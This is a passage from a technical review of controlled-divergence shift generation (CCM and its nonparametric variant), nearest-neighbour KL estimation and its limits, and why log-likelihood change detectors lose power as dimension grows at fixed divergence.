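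In high dimensions the densities can become too small for a computer to represent. Carrera and Boracchi therefore replace the sum over components by its largest term. If component i* has the largest weighted density at x, they use

log p0(x) ≈ log( k λi* ) + log N(x; μi*, Σi*).

This is an upper bound, because a sum of k terms is at most k times the largest. (The 2016 paper prints a different formula, with kλi* multiplying the whole log density, which is not a bound when the weights are unequal.)

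The approximation exceeds the true log density by between 0 and log k. Much of this error can cancel when CCM subtracts one log density from the other, and the error is also small if the components lie far apart, since one of them then dominates almost everywhere. But the error in the sKL can reach 2 log k, or 2.8 nats with four components, which is more than the usual target of 1. A new implementation can avoid the underflow without approximating by subtracting the largest log term before exponentiating and adding it back after summing, which takes about the same amount of computation.

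Most of the computing time goes into Mahalanobis distances. For each sample and each of the k components, CCM multiplies a vector by a d × d matrix, so one estimate of the sKL with n samples per set takes on the order of d²kn operations. With 50 dimensions, four components and 10,000 samples per set, each doubling or bisection step takes about 100 million operations.

Simulation noise also limits the precision of the sKL estimate. For a pure mean shift with an sKL of 1, the standard error is √(2/n) if the two sets are independent and have n draws each. Reducing it to 0.01, the tolerance in Carrera and Boracchi's experiments, takes 20,000 draws per set. If the builder instead makes the second set by moving the draws in the first, the errors in the two averages cancel completely for a mean shift of a single Gaussian.

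### Why the search ends

Carrera and Boracchi prove that both loops finish after a finite number of steps when the density is a Gaussian mixture. For the doubling loop, they need to show that the sKL grows without limit as the translation gets longer. They start from KL(P0, P1), which can't exceed the sKL, and apply Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

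KL(P0, P1) ≥ ∫ p0(x) log p0(x) dx − log f(v), with f(v) = ∫ p0(x) p0(Qx + v) dx.

The first integral is finite and does not depend on v. The function f measures the overlap between the original density and the shifted one. As v grows, this overlap goes to zero, so −log f(v) goes to infinity, and therefore so does the sKL.

They argue that the overlap vanishes because f is continuous and its integral over all v equals 1. This isn't quite enough, because a continuous function with a finite integral can have ever narrower spikes arbitrarily far from the origin. The conclusion still holds, since the overlap of two Gaussian mixtures is a Gaussian mixture in v, which goes to zero.

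The proof that bisection finds a solution uses the intermediate value theorem. The method scales the initial angles and length by a fraction t between 0 and 1. The sKL is 0 at t = 0 and above κ at t = 1, so if it varies continuously, it must equal κ somewhere in between. To prove continuity, Carrera and Boracchi show that far from the origin, the log density of a mixture grows at most as fast as ‖x‖² while the density itself decays exponentially, so the integral for the sKL converges for every t. With several clusters, the sKL may rise and fall as t increases, and more than one t may give κ, but bisection always keeps one of them between its two endpoints.

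Both theorems are about the exact sKL of the fitted mixture. They don't cover the Monte Carlo estimate or the iteration limit in the authors' MATLAB package. They also don't establish that the sKL of the real data is close to κ, which depends on how well the mixture fits.

### CCM against offsets and swaps

Carrera and Boracchi also ran CCM, with a target sKL of 1, on the Gaussian datasets where the sKL of the two offsets and the component swap had grown with dimension. With CCM, the sKL was exactly 1 at every dimension from 1 to 128, as plotted on a logarithmic scale that runs to 10,000 to fit the other shifts. They call this unsurprising because a one-component mixture is exactly the right model for Gaussian data.

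The same swap of two components can produce a larger shift in higher dimensions. Every component is standardised, so swapping the two components of a two-dimensional Gaussian changes nothing, because the covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and the same correlation in both off-diagonal entries. With more components, the swapped pair also exchange their correlations with all the others, so each added component can make the swap easier to detect.

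Both papers tested on real data from MiniBooNE, a physics experiment that distinguishes two kinds of neutrino. The muon class has 93,108 samples, each with 50 components. Each of the 1,000 runs per dimension used d of the 50 components, picked at random. The 2017 paper used about a third of the samples to find the shift and the rest to measure it. The sKL of CCM's shifts stayed near the target of 1 throughout, while the sKL of the other shifts rose with dimension, on a plot whose scale runs to 100.

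They acknowledge that this comparison favours CCM, because they used Gaussian mixtures both to choose the shift and to measure it. An error shared by both mixtures would not show up in the results, so they also looked at what happened when a detector ran on the data.

The detector compared two windows of 50 log-likelihood scores, computed under a mixture fitted to 200d original samples. It used either the t-statistic or the Lepage statistic, which responds to changes in both location and spread. With CCM, the power of both tests fell as the dimension rose. This matches detectability loss, the fall in power of log-likelihood monitoring as the dimension rises at a constant sKL. With the offsets and the swap, power rose with the dimension. Alippi, Boracchi and Carrera had already found the same trends for CCM, the full offset and the swap, using a t-test on windows of 200.

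So the same detector on the same dataset appears to get better or worse with dimension, depending on how the experimenter makes the shift. This is strong evidence that offsets and swaps do not isolate the effect of dimension, but weaker evidence that CCM isolates it, because power would also fall if the true sKL of CCM's shifts were shrinking. The detector also isn't fully independent of CCM, since both use a Gaussian mixture.

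Bisection found the shift quickly, generally in fewer than 20 iterations on MiniBooNE with κ = 1 and ε = 0.01. The run that Carrera and Boracchi plot in detail took 18. Fitting the mixture took longer, but is only needed once per dataset.

### When the mixture gives the wrong number

A poor fit can make the sKL wrong by an amount that itself depends on the dimension. Suppose that the data have d independent components with Laplace distributions, each with variance 1. The builder fits a single Gaussian, which gets every mean and variance right. A shift of 1/√d in every component then has an sKL of 1 under the fitted model in any dimension. The true values are higher:

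| Laplace components | sKL under the fitted Gaussian | True sKL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.91 |

The true sKL grows by almost half between 1 and 100 dimensions in an experiment meant to hold it constant. Measuring the shift on held-out samples would not expose the error, because for a translation the average log ratio under a Gaussian model depends only on the data's mean and covariance, which the model matches.

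More components would help, but it is hard to add enough. Three Gaussians might describe one Laplace variable fairly well, but describing ten independent ones equally well would take every combination, or 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) components. Cross-validation will choose far fewer because there isn't enough data to fit that many. On MiniBooNE, the 2016 paper selected two components and the 2017 paper used four, without commenting on the difference. A given shift would generally have a different sKL under each model.

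Too little data causes a different error. Each component of a mixture in 128 dimensions has 8,256 separate covariance entries to estimate. Suppose the true distribution is a standard Gaussian, which rotation does not change, and the builder estimates its covariance from 1,024 samples. By chance, the estimated variance will be larger in some directions than in others, so rotation appears to change the distribution. With a target sKL of 1, this apparent change accounts for more than nine tenths of the computed sKL, and the true sKL is only about 0.06. Held-out samples do reveal this error, because the log ratio that the rotation produces averages to zero over real data. Since CCM stayed near 1 on held-out MiniBooNE samples, this overfitting was probably not serious there.

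*Kernel QuantTree* (Stucchi, Rizzo and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem with a detector that divides the input space into bins. When one version, which relies on a fitted Gaussian mixture, was trained on 4,096 samples, its false-alarm rate moved further from the 5% target as the dimension rose to 128. With 16,384 samples, the deviation was much smaller and the fitted covariance matrices were better conditioned, meaning that the ratio of their largest to smallest variance was lower.

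They also tested whether single components of their real datasets were Gaussian and rejected this for every dataset, including MiniBooNE. This rules out modelling the data with one Gaussian but not with a Gaussian mixture, whose distribution along a single data component can be far from Gaussian.

In the same paper, Stucchi and colleagues, including Boracchi, who helped invent CCM, used it for artificial data from known Gaussians and mixtures. For most of their real datasets, they moved the data in a random direction by an amount that depended on the variance of each component, so the sKL of those shifts is unknown. For the artificial mixtures, they applied CCM to each Gaussian component separately and set the divergence of each to 1. Because KL is convex, this guarantees only that the divergence of the whole mixture is at most 1, and it can be much smaller if the moved components land on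 top of one another.

### Data and shifts outside the method's reach

CCM requires a density that is positive everywhere, which rules out many ordinary datasets. If a column contains whole numbers, a rotation turns them into fractions, and a detector that checks for whole numbers will catch the shift every time. The true sKL is then infinite, although the value computed from the mixture is finite. Columns with many repeated values have the same problem. Stucchi and colleagues found so many repeated values that they added a little noise to several datasets, including MiniBooNE, to protect their histograms. Adding noise before applying CCM would also make the sKL finite, but the result would depend on the amount of noise. Carrera and Boracchi say that categorical data would need a different kind of shift.

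The method also assumes that samples are independent. Shuffling a time series and drawing from it at random destroys any information about how one value leads to the next. Carrera and Boracchi recommend extracting features first, such as the errors of a model that predicts the series, and applying CCM to those. This gives a shift of known size in the features, but the rotated features may not correspond to any possible raw input.

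A rotation and a translation cannot make the data spread out or contract. Alippi and colleagues left out such changes of dispersion in 2015, arguing that monitoring the length of the input vector would detect them. Carrera and Boracchi list them as future work.

This omission affects which detectors do well. A roto-translation stretches nothing, so P0 and P1 have the same entropy. The average log-likelihood under P0 therefore falls by exactly KL(P1, P0) after the shift and can never rise. Alippi and colleagues therefore used a one-sided t-test that detects only a fall. But if every component of a centred Gaussian contracts to half its standard deviation, the inputs move towards the peak of the density and their average log-likelihood rises. The one-sided test would miss that shift however many inputs it had, and no shift built with CCM would reveal this weakness.

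For data that a Gaussian mixture can't describe, Carrera and Boracchi offer a nonparametric version of CCM, which runs the same search but estimates the sKL from distances between samples. They used it on a dataset of protein measurements after inspecting its components, singly and in pairs, and judging that a mixture did not fit.

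## Measuring the divergence from samples alone

NP-CCM is Carrera and Boracchi's nonparametric version of CCM. At each doubling or bisection step, it draws two non-overlapping sets of real samples, rotates and translates one set, and estimates the KL divergence in both directions from the distances between samples.

### The nearest-neighbour estimator

The estimator comes from Pérez-Cruz, in *Estimation of Information Theoretic Measures for Continuous Random Variables*. With n0 original samples, n1 shifted samples and d dimensions,

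KL(P0, P1) ≈ (d/n0) Σ log(si/ri) + log( n1/(n0 − 1) ).

Here ri is the distance from the i-th original sample to the nearest other original sample, and si is its distance to the nearest shifted sample. If shifted data are sparse where the original data lie, si tends to be longer than ri and the estimate is positive. The factor d appears because the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, and the last term corrects for unequal sample sizes. (The NP-CCM paper prints the ratio upside down, which reverses the sign of the sum.)

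Each distance gives a crude density estimate, based on one sample per ball of radius ri. These estimates don't converge. However large the sample, the true density divided by its estimate behaves like an exponential random variable with mean 1. But the logarithm of that variable has mean −0.577 everywhere, for both densities, so the average error cancels when one log density is subtracted from the other. Pérez-Cruz uses this to prove that the KL estimate converges.

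He presents the proof as needing no extra conditions on the densities. *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (Çadırcı and Singull, 2026) states the result with several conditions, including bounded densities and finite moments of order greater than the dimension d. The moment condition gets stricter as d rises, which matters for heavy-tailed data.

The cancellation also needs samples from both distributions. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) shows that when one density is known instead, the simplest estimator stays biased even with unlimited data, unless the number of neighbours it uses grows with the sample. With one neighbour, the remaining bias is 0.58 nats, which is large relative to a target of 1.

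### What NP-CCM gives up

CCM's convergence proofs relied on properties of Gaussian mixtures that an unknown density may lack. Carrera and Boracchi say the doubling loop still works if the density is bounded. For bisection, they need a single integrable function that bounds the KL integrand for every rotation and translation, and they concede that this is difficult to verify for densities that are not Gaussian mixtures.

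These conditions concern the exact sKL, but NP-CCM uses an estimate computed from freshly drawn samples each time, so the same shift can get two different values. One inaccurate estimate can make bisection discard the half of the range that contains the answer. An implementation therefore has to handle runs that never converge.

NP-CCM missed its target on Gaussian data, where the closed formula gives the true sKL. With 20,000 samples and a target of 1, the true sKL reached 2 at four dimensions. The search stops when the estimate is close to 1, so the estimate must have been about half the true value. Carrera and Boracchi attribute the error to the sample size.

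Correlation probably contributed too, since the covariance matrices in the experiment were random and standardising each component doesn't remove correlations. Stretching the data along one direction leaves the KL unchanged but can change which samples are nearest neighbours. For a mean shift of a spherical four-dimensional Gaussian, with an sKL of 1 and 10,000 samples on each side, the underestimate is only 10 to 15% by a rough calculation. Transforming the data so that the sample covariance becomes the identity would not change the KL and might reduce the error considerably.

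Carrera and Boracchi used at most four of the nine components in the protein data because more would have required too many samples. The estimated sKL on held-out data stayed near 1, which they take as evidence of control. But they measured it with the same nearest-neighbour estimator they had used to control it, so a bias common to both steps would not show. They ran their separate check with a change detector only on CCM and MiniBooNE. Given the factor of two on four-dimensional Gaussians, the protein result is weak evidence that the true sKL was near 1.

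### Why more dimensions need so many more samples

A nearest-neighbour estimate treats the density as roughly constant between a sample and its nearest neighbour. Among 10,000 samples from a standard Gaussian, a typical sample's nearest neighbour is about a quarter of a standard deviation away in four dimensions and more than three standard deviations away in 20. A mean shift with an sKL of 1 moves the data by only one standard deviation.

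Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, show that for smooth densities with Gaussian-like tails, the bias shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the size of the smaller sample and d is the dimension. Halving the bias therefore takes about 2.8 times as many samples in one dimension, 8 times as many in four, 64 times in ten and 67 million times in 50. In their simulations of a Gaussian mean shift, the measured exponents were 0.68, 0.47 and 0.36 in one, two and three dimensions, compared with predicted values of 0.67, 0.50 and 0.40.

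They also prove that no other estimator can do much better in the worst case over all densities that meet their assumptions, though particular pairs of distributions can be easier. In their simulations, the bias fell faster than predicted when the two Gaussians differed only in variance. The bound doesn't apply to CCM, which assumes a mixture with few components and therefore needs far fewer samples. If that assumption is wrong, more data won't remove the error.

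The bias also depends on the direction of the divergence. In a companion paper, *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Estimation of Continuous Distributions*, Pérez-Cruz compared a wide two-dimensional Gaussian with a narrow one. The estimate of the KL from narrow to wide (0.63 nats by the Gaussian formula) converged quickly, because every sample from the narrow Gaussian has samples from the wide one nearby. The estimate from wide to narrow (1.77 nats) converged much more slowly, because many samples from the wide Gaussian lie where the narrow one has almost no data.

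The same paper shows that a large estimate can be misleading. For handwritten threes and twos from MNIST, with 784 pixels per image, the estimate levelled off at about 260 nats. Pérez-Cruz did not believe this was the true divergence, since he was resampling from only about 7,000 images of each digit. Dividing the estimate by 784 shows that a three's nearest neighbour among the twos was typically about 40% further away than its nearest neighbour among the other threes. If the digits vary along only 15 directions, the same distances imply about 5 nats.

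The estimator was still a good detector. With five images per batch, Pérez-Cruz reports an error rate of 1%, compared with 34% for an MMD test. A detector only needs its values to differ between shifted and unshifted data, and the nearest-neighbour estimate averages zero when there is no shift.

### No guarantee above log N

Large divergences are hard to measure for a separate reason, which holds in any dimension. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that if a procedure computes a high-confidence lower bound on the KL divergence from N samples, and is valid for every pair of distributions, the bound will almost never exceed ln N.

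For the proof, suppose that a tester knows P0 exactly and has N samples from P1. Let P1′ be the distribution that draws from P1 with probability 1 − 1/N and from P0 with probability 1/N. Its density is everywhere at least 1/N times that of P0, so KL(P0, P1′) is at most ln N. But with probability at least a quarter, none of N draws from P1′ comes from P0, and the data are then distributed exactly like N samples from P1. So if a procedure is wrong with probability at most δ on data from P1′, its answer can exceed ln N with probability at most 4δ on data from P1.

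With 20,000 samples the ceiling is 9.9 nats, and with a million it is 13.8. Certifying a shift of 50 nats would take about 5 × 10²¹ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit for a tester with only samples from both distributions. With about 7,000 MNIST digits per class, the ceiling is about 9 nats, so the estimate of 260 could not have been certified.

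The limit does not explain NP-CCM's failure, because ln N is already above 1 with three samples. It also does not rule out estimates without a guarantee, or bounds that assume something about the distributions. But a test builder needs an upper bound as well as a lower one, and an upper bound is harder to get. If one original input in a billion falls where P1 has zero density, KL(P0, P1) is infinite, yet 20,000 samples will almost never include such an input. So without assumptions about the distributions, no finite sample can show that a shift is as small as labelled.

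### What a classifier can certify

A classifier trained to tell original from shifted samples gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between P0 and P1. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P0 and P1 assign to any one set of inputs. For the set of inputs that the classifier labels "shifted", this difference is the classifier's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. That equals 2a − 1, where a is the classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two kinds of input, measured on held-out data. TV is therefore at least 2a − 1.

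By Pinsker's inequality, the KL in either direction is at least 2·TV², and therefore at least 2(2a − 1)² nats. For a = 0.9, TV is at least 0.8 and the KL is at least 1.28 nats. The number of held-out samples needed to check the accuracy doesn't depend on the dimension. With 1,000 of each kind, sampling error lowers the certified bound only to about 1.21 nats.

The true divergence can be much larger. If the shift is a Gaussian mean shift and the best achievable accuracy is 90%, the KL divergence is 3.28 nats in each direction. Part of the gap comes from Pinsker's inequality, whose bound cannot exceed 2 nats even for a perfect classifier. Reducing each input to a yes or a no also contributes, because it discards the strength of the evidence. A poorly trained classifier widens the gap further, and an accuracy of 50% may only mean that the classifier missed the shift.

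For the sKL there is a tighter bound. Processing data can't increase a divergence, so the sKL of the inputs is at least the sKL of the classifier's answers, which gives

sKL ≥ 2(2a − 1) ln( a/(1 − a) ).

At a = 0.9 this is 3.5 nats, compared with a true value of 6.6 in the Gaussian example. It has no fixed upper limit, but certifying a tiny error rate requires a large held-out set, so the certified value still grows only logarithmically with the sample size.

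The gap is similar for small shifts. In *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026) trained a small network to separate two four-dimensional Gaussians whose means were one standard deviation apart. Its error rate on each class came close to the minimum possible, about 31%. At that minimum, the tighter bound certifies an sKL of 0.62, while the true value is 1.

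This makes the classifier more useful as a check on CCM than as a replacement. If CCM gives an sKL of 1 but a classifier is reliably right more than about 74% of the time, the true sKL must be higher. This check would easily detect a rotation that turned whole numbers into fractions, but it could miss subtler errors. In the earlier example of 100 Laplace components, a fitted Gaussian gave an sKL of 1 when the true value was 1.91, yet even the best classifier would be right only about 76% of the time.

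### Learned ratios and one-dimensional projections

A classifier that outputs probabilities contains more information than its yes-or-no answers. With equal numbers of original and shifted samples, the log of its odds for "original" estimates log(p0/p1), and the average of this over held-out original samples estimates KL(P0, P1). Other methods fit the ratio p0/p1 directly. Many use the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which says that for any bounded function f,

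KL(P0, P1) ≥ E₀ f(x) − ln E₁ exp(f(x)),

where E₀ and E₁ are averages under P0 and P1. A neural network can search for the f that makes the right side largest. The trouble is the exponential, because a few rare inputs with large f can dominate its average and never turn up in the sample. McAllester and Stratos point out that a network that fits its samples too well can make the computed value as large as the range of f allows. They also found an error in a published proof that one such method, MINE, needs only a moderate number of samples.

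*A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation* (2026) tries to avoid this training by computing the log ratio in closed form. Its estimator beat kernel density estimation and direct use of variational formulas on a two-dimensional problem. The experiments go up to 128 dimensions with 10,000 training samples.

*Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics* (Stein and de Frutos, 2026) estimates divergence using only the order of the data. In one dimension, the method counts how many of K draws from one distribution fall below a draw from the other. If the distributions are the same, every count from 0 to K is equally likely, and the divergence of the counts from uniform is a lower bound on the true divergence. In 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, the estimates were steadier than those of a neural estimator and needed fewer samples. But the components in that experiment were independent,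 so the method could add up one-dimensional estimates.

For general data, the estimate is an average over random one-dimensional projections. This average is still a lower bound, but it is a poor measure for holding a shift constant across dimensions. When the mean of an isotropic Gaussian shifts in d dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/d of the squared shift, so the average projected KL is the true KL divided by d. Keeping the projected value fixed would therefore make the true sKL grow in proportion to d, just as the one-standard-deviation offset does.

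### Whether to use a different distance

Other distances are easier to estimate, or remain finite when the KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P0 into P1. The energy distance is twice the average distance between an original and a shifted input, minus the average distance between two original inputs, minus the average distance between two shifted inputs.

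| Measure | Typical error with n samples | Effect of changing the data's units | What it says about detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, no density model | Bias of about n^(−2/(d+2)) for smooth densities | None on the true value | How fast the best batch test's miss probability falls |
| TV bound from a fixed classifier | 1/√n in any dimension | None on the true TV | The best balanced accuracy on one input is (1 + TV)/2 |
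| Wasserstein | About n^(−1/d) above two dimensions | Grows in proportion | No direct link |
| MMD | At most of order 1/√n | Depends on the bandwidth | Signal for a test with the same kernel |
| Energy distance | About 1/√n | Grows in proportion | Signal for an energy-distance test |

The energy distance has low sampling error, but it is a poor measure of shift size across dimensions, for the same reason as MMD. For a round Gaussian with a mean shift of length 1, the energy distance is about 1/√(2d), so it falls from roughly 0.22 in ten dimensions to 0.07 in 100 while the sKL stays at 1. Holding the energy distance constant as the dimension grows would make the shift steadily easier to detect.

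The Wasserstein distance has a different problem, which is that shifting the data by one unit gives a distance of 1 however spread out the data are. For Gaussian data, the same shift has an sKL of 0.01 and is almost undetectable if the standard deviation in that direction is 10, but has an sKL of 100 if the standard deviation is 0.1. When P0 and P1 don't overlap, though, the Wasserstein distance still increases as they move apart, while the KL is infinite throughout. It is therefore a reasonable way to grade shifts that any ideal detector would catch, provided that the units are meaningful.

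## How detectors fare when the divergence is fixed and the dimension grows

In the CCM experiments on MiniBooNE, log-likelihood monitoring lost power to detect changes as the dimension grew, with sKL held constant. Alippi and colleagues had already derived this effect, called detectability loss, mathematically. It occurs even when the monitor has the exact density of the original data.

### Why the log-likelihood loses the signal

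Write L(x) = log p0(x) for the score, and E₀, E₁, var₀ and var₁ for averages and variances under P0 and P1. Alippi and colleagues measure how visible a shift is by its signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = (E₀L − E₁L)² / (var₀L + var₁L).

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the squared change in the average score divided by the noise in the scores before and after the shift. With n inputs per window, the t-statistic is centred near √(n · SNR), so the SNR largely determines how often a t-test on the scores detects the shift.

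For a rotation and translation, the numerator has a simple form. Because the entropy stays the same, E₁ log p1 = E₀ log p0, and the fall in the average score is exactly

KL(P1, P0) = E₁ log p1 − E₁ log p0 = E₀L − E₁L.

The published proof uses a change of variables to show only that the fall is at most the sKL, which is enough for the theorem.

The denominator needs an assumption about P0. If P0 is Gaussian, L is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. That squared distance is a sum of d independent squared standard Gaussians, which has variance 2d, so var₀L = d/2. Dropping var₁L from the denominator can only raise the ratio, so

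SNR ≤ sKL² / (d/2) = C/d, with C = 2 sKL².

The average score falls by at most the sKL, which is fixed, while the variance of the score grows with every added component. This is because components that haven't shifted still vary from one input to the next, and the score includes all of that variation. Heyden, Fouché and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector for High-Dimensional Data Streams*, describe the unaffected dimensions as "diluting" the change, although these dimensions don't reduce the sKL.

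The result extends to other distributions with independent components, because each component then adds its own term to the variance of L. A Gaussian component adds 0.5, and a Laplace component, with its heavier tails, adds 1. The variance always grows as components are added, but the bound goes to zero only if the added terms don't shrink too quickly. There is no general formula for dependent components, so Alippi and colleagues used simulations. For random mixtures of two Gaussians, the variance again grew in proportion to the dimension.

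### A mean shift of one standard deviation

The bound is loose, but for a pure mean shift the ratio has an exact value. Let P0 be Gaussian and let the mean move by a Mahalanobis distance of 1, so that the sKL is 1. The average score falls by 0.5. The variance is d/2 before the shift and d/2 + 1 after it, which gives

SNR = 0.25 / (d + 1).

With two windows of 500 inputs and a 5% false-alarm rate, a one-sided t-test therefore has power of about

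Φ( √(125/(d + 1)) − 1.645 ).

The detector's power is 0.96 in 10 dimensions, 0.62 in 32 and 0.25 in 128. To keep the same power, the windows would have to grow in proportion to the dimension.

Replacing the t-test with another test on the same scores can't help much. In high dimensions, the scores are nearly Gaussian before and after the shift, and the sKL between the two distributions is only about 0.5/d. At d = 128, the inputs have an sKL of 1, but their log-likelihoods have an sKL of about 0.004, because the monitor discards the rest of the evidence when it reduces each input to a single number.

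### The experiments at an sKL of 1

Alippi and colleagues first tested Gaussian data with random means and covariances in 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 dimensions. They ran 10,000 streams at each dimension, each with 500 inputs before a roto-translation and 500 after. A one-sided t-test and the Lepage test both lost power substantially as the dimension grew, even with the exact density.

Detection got worse when the density was estimated from 100 training samples per dimension, and worst when it was estimated from 100 samples in total, whatever the dimension. A rough calculation for a mean shift shows why keeping the total fixed does so much harm. Estimating the covariance from N samples in d dimensions multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by about 1 − d/N. The loss is only 1% with 100 samples per dimension, but 64% with 100 samples in 64 dimensions, where power drops from 0.40 to about 0.21.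 In 128 dimensions, a covariance matrix estimated from 100 samples has no inverse, so the log-likelihood can't be computed without some correction.

They then used two real datasets: laboratory measurements of 3,258 white wines, with 11 components, and the MiniBooNE data. For each dimension, they picked components at random, fitted one Gaussian mixture to the whole dataset to set the shift, and fitted another to 200 samples per dimension for the monitor. Across 5,000 runs per setting, power fell steadily with dimension on both datasets. The Lepage test did better than the t-test, the reverse of the Gaussian result. They attribute this to mixtures giving log-likelihoods with several peaks.

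By about ten dimensions, power had almost halved. They conclude that detectability loss isn't only a problem for very large data.

This decline is much faster than predicted by the mean-shift formula, which still gives a power of 0.96 at d = 10. For power to drop to one half there, the signal-to-noise ratio would have to be about a quarter of the Gaussian value. Clusters of unequal spread could cause this. Suppose the data form two equally common, well-separated clusters in ten dimensions, and one has twice the standard deviation of the other in every direction. Inputs from the wider cluster have much lower density, so the variance of the log-likelihood is about 17 instead of 5. Heavy tails would also add noise. The true sKL may also have been below 1 because the mixture fitted the real data poorly. The experiment shows that power can fall early on real data, but it can't separate these causes,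 so it doesn't show that dimension alone is responsible.

The power of the tests also depended on how the monitor approximated the mixture density. One version used only the component with the largest weighted density, and the other averaged the log densities of all the components. The averaging version had a much larger variance and gave less powerful tests on both datasets, although the shifts were the same.

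### What the theorem leaves open

Alippi and colleagues describe change detection as becoming "intrinsically more challenging" with dimension, but their theorem supports this only for monitors that use only the log-likelihood. When the sKL is 1, a detector that scores inputs along the known direction of a mean shift has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 in any number of dimensions.

Even without knowing the direction, a monitor can do much better than the log-likelihood by comparing the means of the two windows. The log-likelihood monitor squares each input's deviation from the original mean before averaging over the window, which lets the noise of every component into the score. Averaging the inputs first cancels most of that noise before any squaring. If the covariance is known, the tester can use the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two window means. For the same mean shift, windows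 and false-alarm rate, the three approaches compare as follows:

| Dimension | t-test on log-likelihoods | Distance between window means | Known direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 32 | 0.62 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 128 | 0.25 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 8,192 | 0.06 | 0.62 | above 0.999 |

Power drops to one half at about 45 dimensions for the log-likelihood and about 11,500 for the window means. The window-mean test loses power at the same rate as the kernel tests, but the loss becomes apparent only at much higher dimensions. It also cannot detect a shift that leaves the mean unchanged, such as a rotation of centred data, whereas the log-likelihood still falls in that case.

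A detector that must judge one input at a time can't average over inputs. In 4,096 dimensions, a mean shift with a Mahalanobis length of 10 has an sKL of 100. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the original mean then averages 4,096 for original inputs and 4,196 for shifted ones, with a standard deviation of just over 90 in both cases. Using this distance as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.78, while the score along the true direction of the shift has an AUROC within a trillionth of 1. To keep the Mahalanobis score's AUROC constant as the dimension d grows, the sKL must grow roughly as the square root of d.

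The C/d bound also requires the shift to be a roto-translation. If a centred Gaussian has 128 independent components and the standard deviation of each shrinks to 93.9% of its original value, the sKL is again 1. But the average log-likelihood rises by 7.5 nats, whereas the mean shift lowers it by half a nat. For a contraction with this sKL, the signal-to-noise ratio rises from 0.25 in one dimension to 0.50 in 128, because the log density ratio for a change of scale depends only on the length of the input, which is what the log-likelihood measures.

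With windows of 500, a two-sided t-test would detect this contraction almost every time, unlike the one-sided test. For single inputs, the usual rule of flagging those with low likelihood gives an AUROC of about 0.24, well below chance, because contracted inputs usually have higher density than original ones.

### Unfamiliar images with higher likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained three kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures of objects such as dogs, trucks and horses. All three gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to CIFAR-10 pictures. A detector that flags low likelihood would therefore treat the house numbers as more normal than the CIFAR-10 pictures.

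The entropy calculation shows when this can happen. Writing H for entropy, and assuming that the model has learned P0 exactly,

E₁L − E₀L = H(P0) − H(P1) − KL(P1, P0).

The average likelihood rises if the entropy of the new data is lower than that of the original data by more than KL(P1, P0). In the contraction above, the entropy falls by 8.0 nats and KL(P1, P0) is 0.5 nats, so the rise is 7.5 nats. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most likely when the new images are "simpler" than the training images, as house numbers are simpler than the varied scenes in CIFAR-10.

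A roto-translation makes the first two terms cancel, so tests built this way will never reproduce the house-number failure for a model that has learned the original density, however large the target sKL. A badly fitted model could show the failure if the shift happened to move the data towards a region where the model assigns too much probability, but raising the sKL wouldn't reliably cause this.

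A log-likelihood monitor chosen because it does well on every roto-translation at an sKL of 5 could still fail completely on simpler images. A test builder can partly address this by also scaling the data. Multiplying every component by a factor s changes the entropy by d log s for any density, so the entropy change is known exactly even when the sKL has to be estimated.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) varied the entropy more directly, using artificial inputs made only of noise. As the noise level increased, the AUROC approached 1 for every dataset. But entropy differences alone did not explain the sensitivity to noise, and the paper points to the divergence term as the other influence, which it says is generally infeasible to compute for real images. Roto-translations allow the opposite experiment because they change the divergence but not the entropy.

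One remedy is to flag likelihoods that are either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes such a test, based on the observation that typical inputs need not have the highest density. For example, a standard Gaussian in 128 dimensions has its highest density at the mean, but nearly all its samples lie about 11 standard deviations away. The test compares an input's likelihood with the empirical distribution of likelihoods under the model, and it worked in several cases where flagging only low likelihoods had failed. It would catch the contraction, but it is still subject to detectability loss under roto-translations because it reduces each input to its likelihood.

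### QuantTree and thresholds that don't depend on the data

A histogram monitor divides the input space into bins, counts how many inputs from a new batch fall in each, and raises an alarm if the counts are too far from what the original data would give. This avoids fitting a density, but a regular grid is useless in high dimensions, because ten intervals per component make 10 billion bins in only ten dimensions.

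Boracchi, Carrera and colleagues (2018), in *QuantTree*, fix the number of bins in advance. Given N original samples and K bins, the method picks a component at random and cuts off one end of it, so that the region removed holds N/K samples. That region is the first bin. The method repeats this on the remaining samples until K bins cover the whole space. For a batch of ν inputs with yk of them in bin k, it computes the Pearson statistic,

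T = Σ (yk − ν/K)² / (ν/K).

This construction is attractive because it controls false alarms. A cut depends only on the order of the samples along one component, so the true probability of the bin has the same distribution whatever the data look like. The distribution of T without a shift therefore depends only on N, K and ν. Boracchi and colleagues could simulate the thresholds once, on one-dimensional uniform data, and use them for any continuous dataset of any dimension. For example, with 4,096 samples, 32 bins and batches of 64, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 46.

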